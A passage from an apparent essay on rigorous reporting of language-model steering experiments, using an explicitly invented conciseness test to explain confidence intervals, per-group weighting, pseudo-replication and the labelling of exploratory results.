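If steering had no effect and each request were equally likely to improve or get worse, an average of 1.5 of the 12 combinations would improve all three requests, whether or not the results at different settings are correlated. Finding two is therefore unremarkable, but readers couldn't have known that from "3/3". If the search was over prompts instead of settings, the report can simply say, "Steering raised conciseness on four of the ten requests we tried, and we show three of those four."

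### The conciseness test with 40 prompts

Suppose the experimenter runs the conciseness test designed earlier, with five steered and five unsteered answers to each request, and adds three random directions. With invented results, the report could read:

> We tested one steering vector on 40 requests drawn at random from a month of English-language logs, ten from each of four groups. We had chosen the layer and strength using 20 other requests. Steering raised conciseness by an average of 0.62 points out of 10 (standard deviation 1.1, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.97, calculated over requests). Conciseness improved on 31 requests, stayed the same on 4 and got worse on 5. The largest loss was 3.0 points, on a request to explain mortgages in depth. Answers covered 91% of the required points with steering and 94% without. Three random directions raised conciseness by an average of 0.05 points. On 20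 requests where steering should have had no effect, it changed one answer, dropping the last sentence of a paragraph the model should have copied.

Improvement on 31 of 40 requests (78%) is much stronger evidence than improvement on 3 of 3, even though the rate is lower. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of requests that improve is 62% to 88%, compared with 44% to 100% for three successes on three random prompts. The same vector could easily produce both results, because if steering improves 78% of requests, three random ones will all improve about 47% of the time.

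A reader learns from "3/3" only that steering raised three scores. The longer report supports a claim about how much steering helps on average, and it shows that some requests get worse and that answers lose a little content. Someone deciding whether to use the vector could weigh those drawbacks against a gain of 0.62 points.

The interval of 0.27 to 0.97 is for the average effect. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the effects on many single requests fall outside it. The interval also doesn't establish that the gain is large enough to matter. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that the smallest worthwhile gain was half a point, the data would be compatible with a true average above or below that.

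Calculating the interval over answers instead of requests would make the result look too precise. The test has 200 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. If the differences within a request have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, treating all 200 pairs as independent gives an interval of about 0.39 to 0.85. This is a third narrower than the interval over requests, although the experimenter tested only 40 requests. Requests that are near-copies of each other cause a similar error. If the 40 requests had been ten rewordings each of four questions, with the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for mathematics templates, his correction would widen the interval over requests to about −0.35 to 1.59, which would still be too narrow because there are only four groups.

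The average of 0.62 gives the four groups equal weight, so an estimate for the company's users needs the results by group:

| Group | Share of requests | Improved | Unchanged | Worse | Mean gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open explanation | 50% | 9 | 1 | 0 | +1.30 | 0.9 |
| Quick fact | 30% | 7 | 2 | 1 | +0.32 | 0.5 |
| Request for detail | 10% | 6 | 1 | 3 | +0.10 | 1.5 |
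| Fixed format | 10% | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.76 | 1.0 |

Weighting each group by its share of requests gives an average gain of 0.83 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 1.18. The share of requests that get worse falls from 12.5% in the test to an estimated 7% in real use, because three of the five losses are among requests for detail, which are rare in real use. The test included only ten requests for detail, and the interval for their average gain runs from about −1.0 to +1.2, so it is unclear whether steering helps or hurts them. The company could leave steering off for those requests until it has tested more of them.

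### Is this too much for exploratory work?

Someone trying out vectors for an afternoon may discard 20 of them before finding one that has an effect. If they had to test each on 40 prompts with a full set of controls, they would explore far fewer ideas. They might also stop sharing quick results, including failures that could save other people time.

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards, but they are sympathetic to this concern. They think it was good for interpretability to begin as a free-form field, and that guidelines should set only minimal requirements. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They see more informal reporting as part of better checking, and propose a platform where researchers could post negative and partial results that don't fit into papers.

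The objection is a good argument against demanding large tests early on, but a weaker one against complete reporting. The rewritten 3/3 sentences require no new experiments, because the experimenter only has to state what they tried, how they chose it and what happened. The main effort is keeping track of the attempts, which a script can do by saving the prompt, settings, random seed and scores on every run. Someone who adjusted settings by hand without a log can still write "after roughly 20 attempts".

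A short report is complete if it includes these facts and is labelled as exploratory. The label works best in the same sentence as the result, because people will quote "3/3" without the paragraph around it. A company that wants to deploy the vector, or a researcher who wants to claim that it works in general, still needs to test it on new prompts.

Marking the start of that test also takes little work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), an interpretability study, recorded its plan as a timestamped commit (a dated entry in the project's public code history) before the confirmatory runs began. It linked every reported number to its settings and random seed, and it disclosed that one of the seven methods it had planned to compare didn't run. An experimenter could record the plan for a steering test in the same way.
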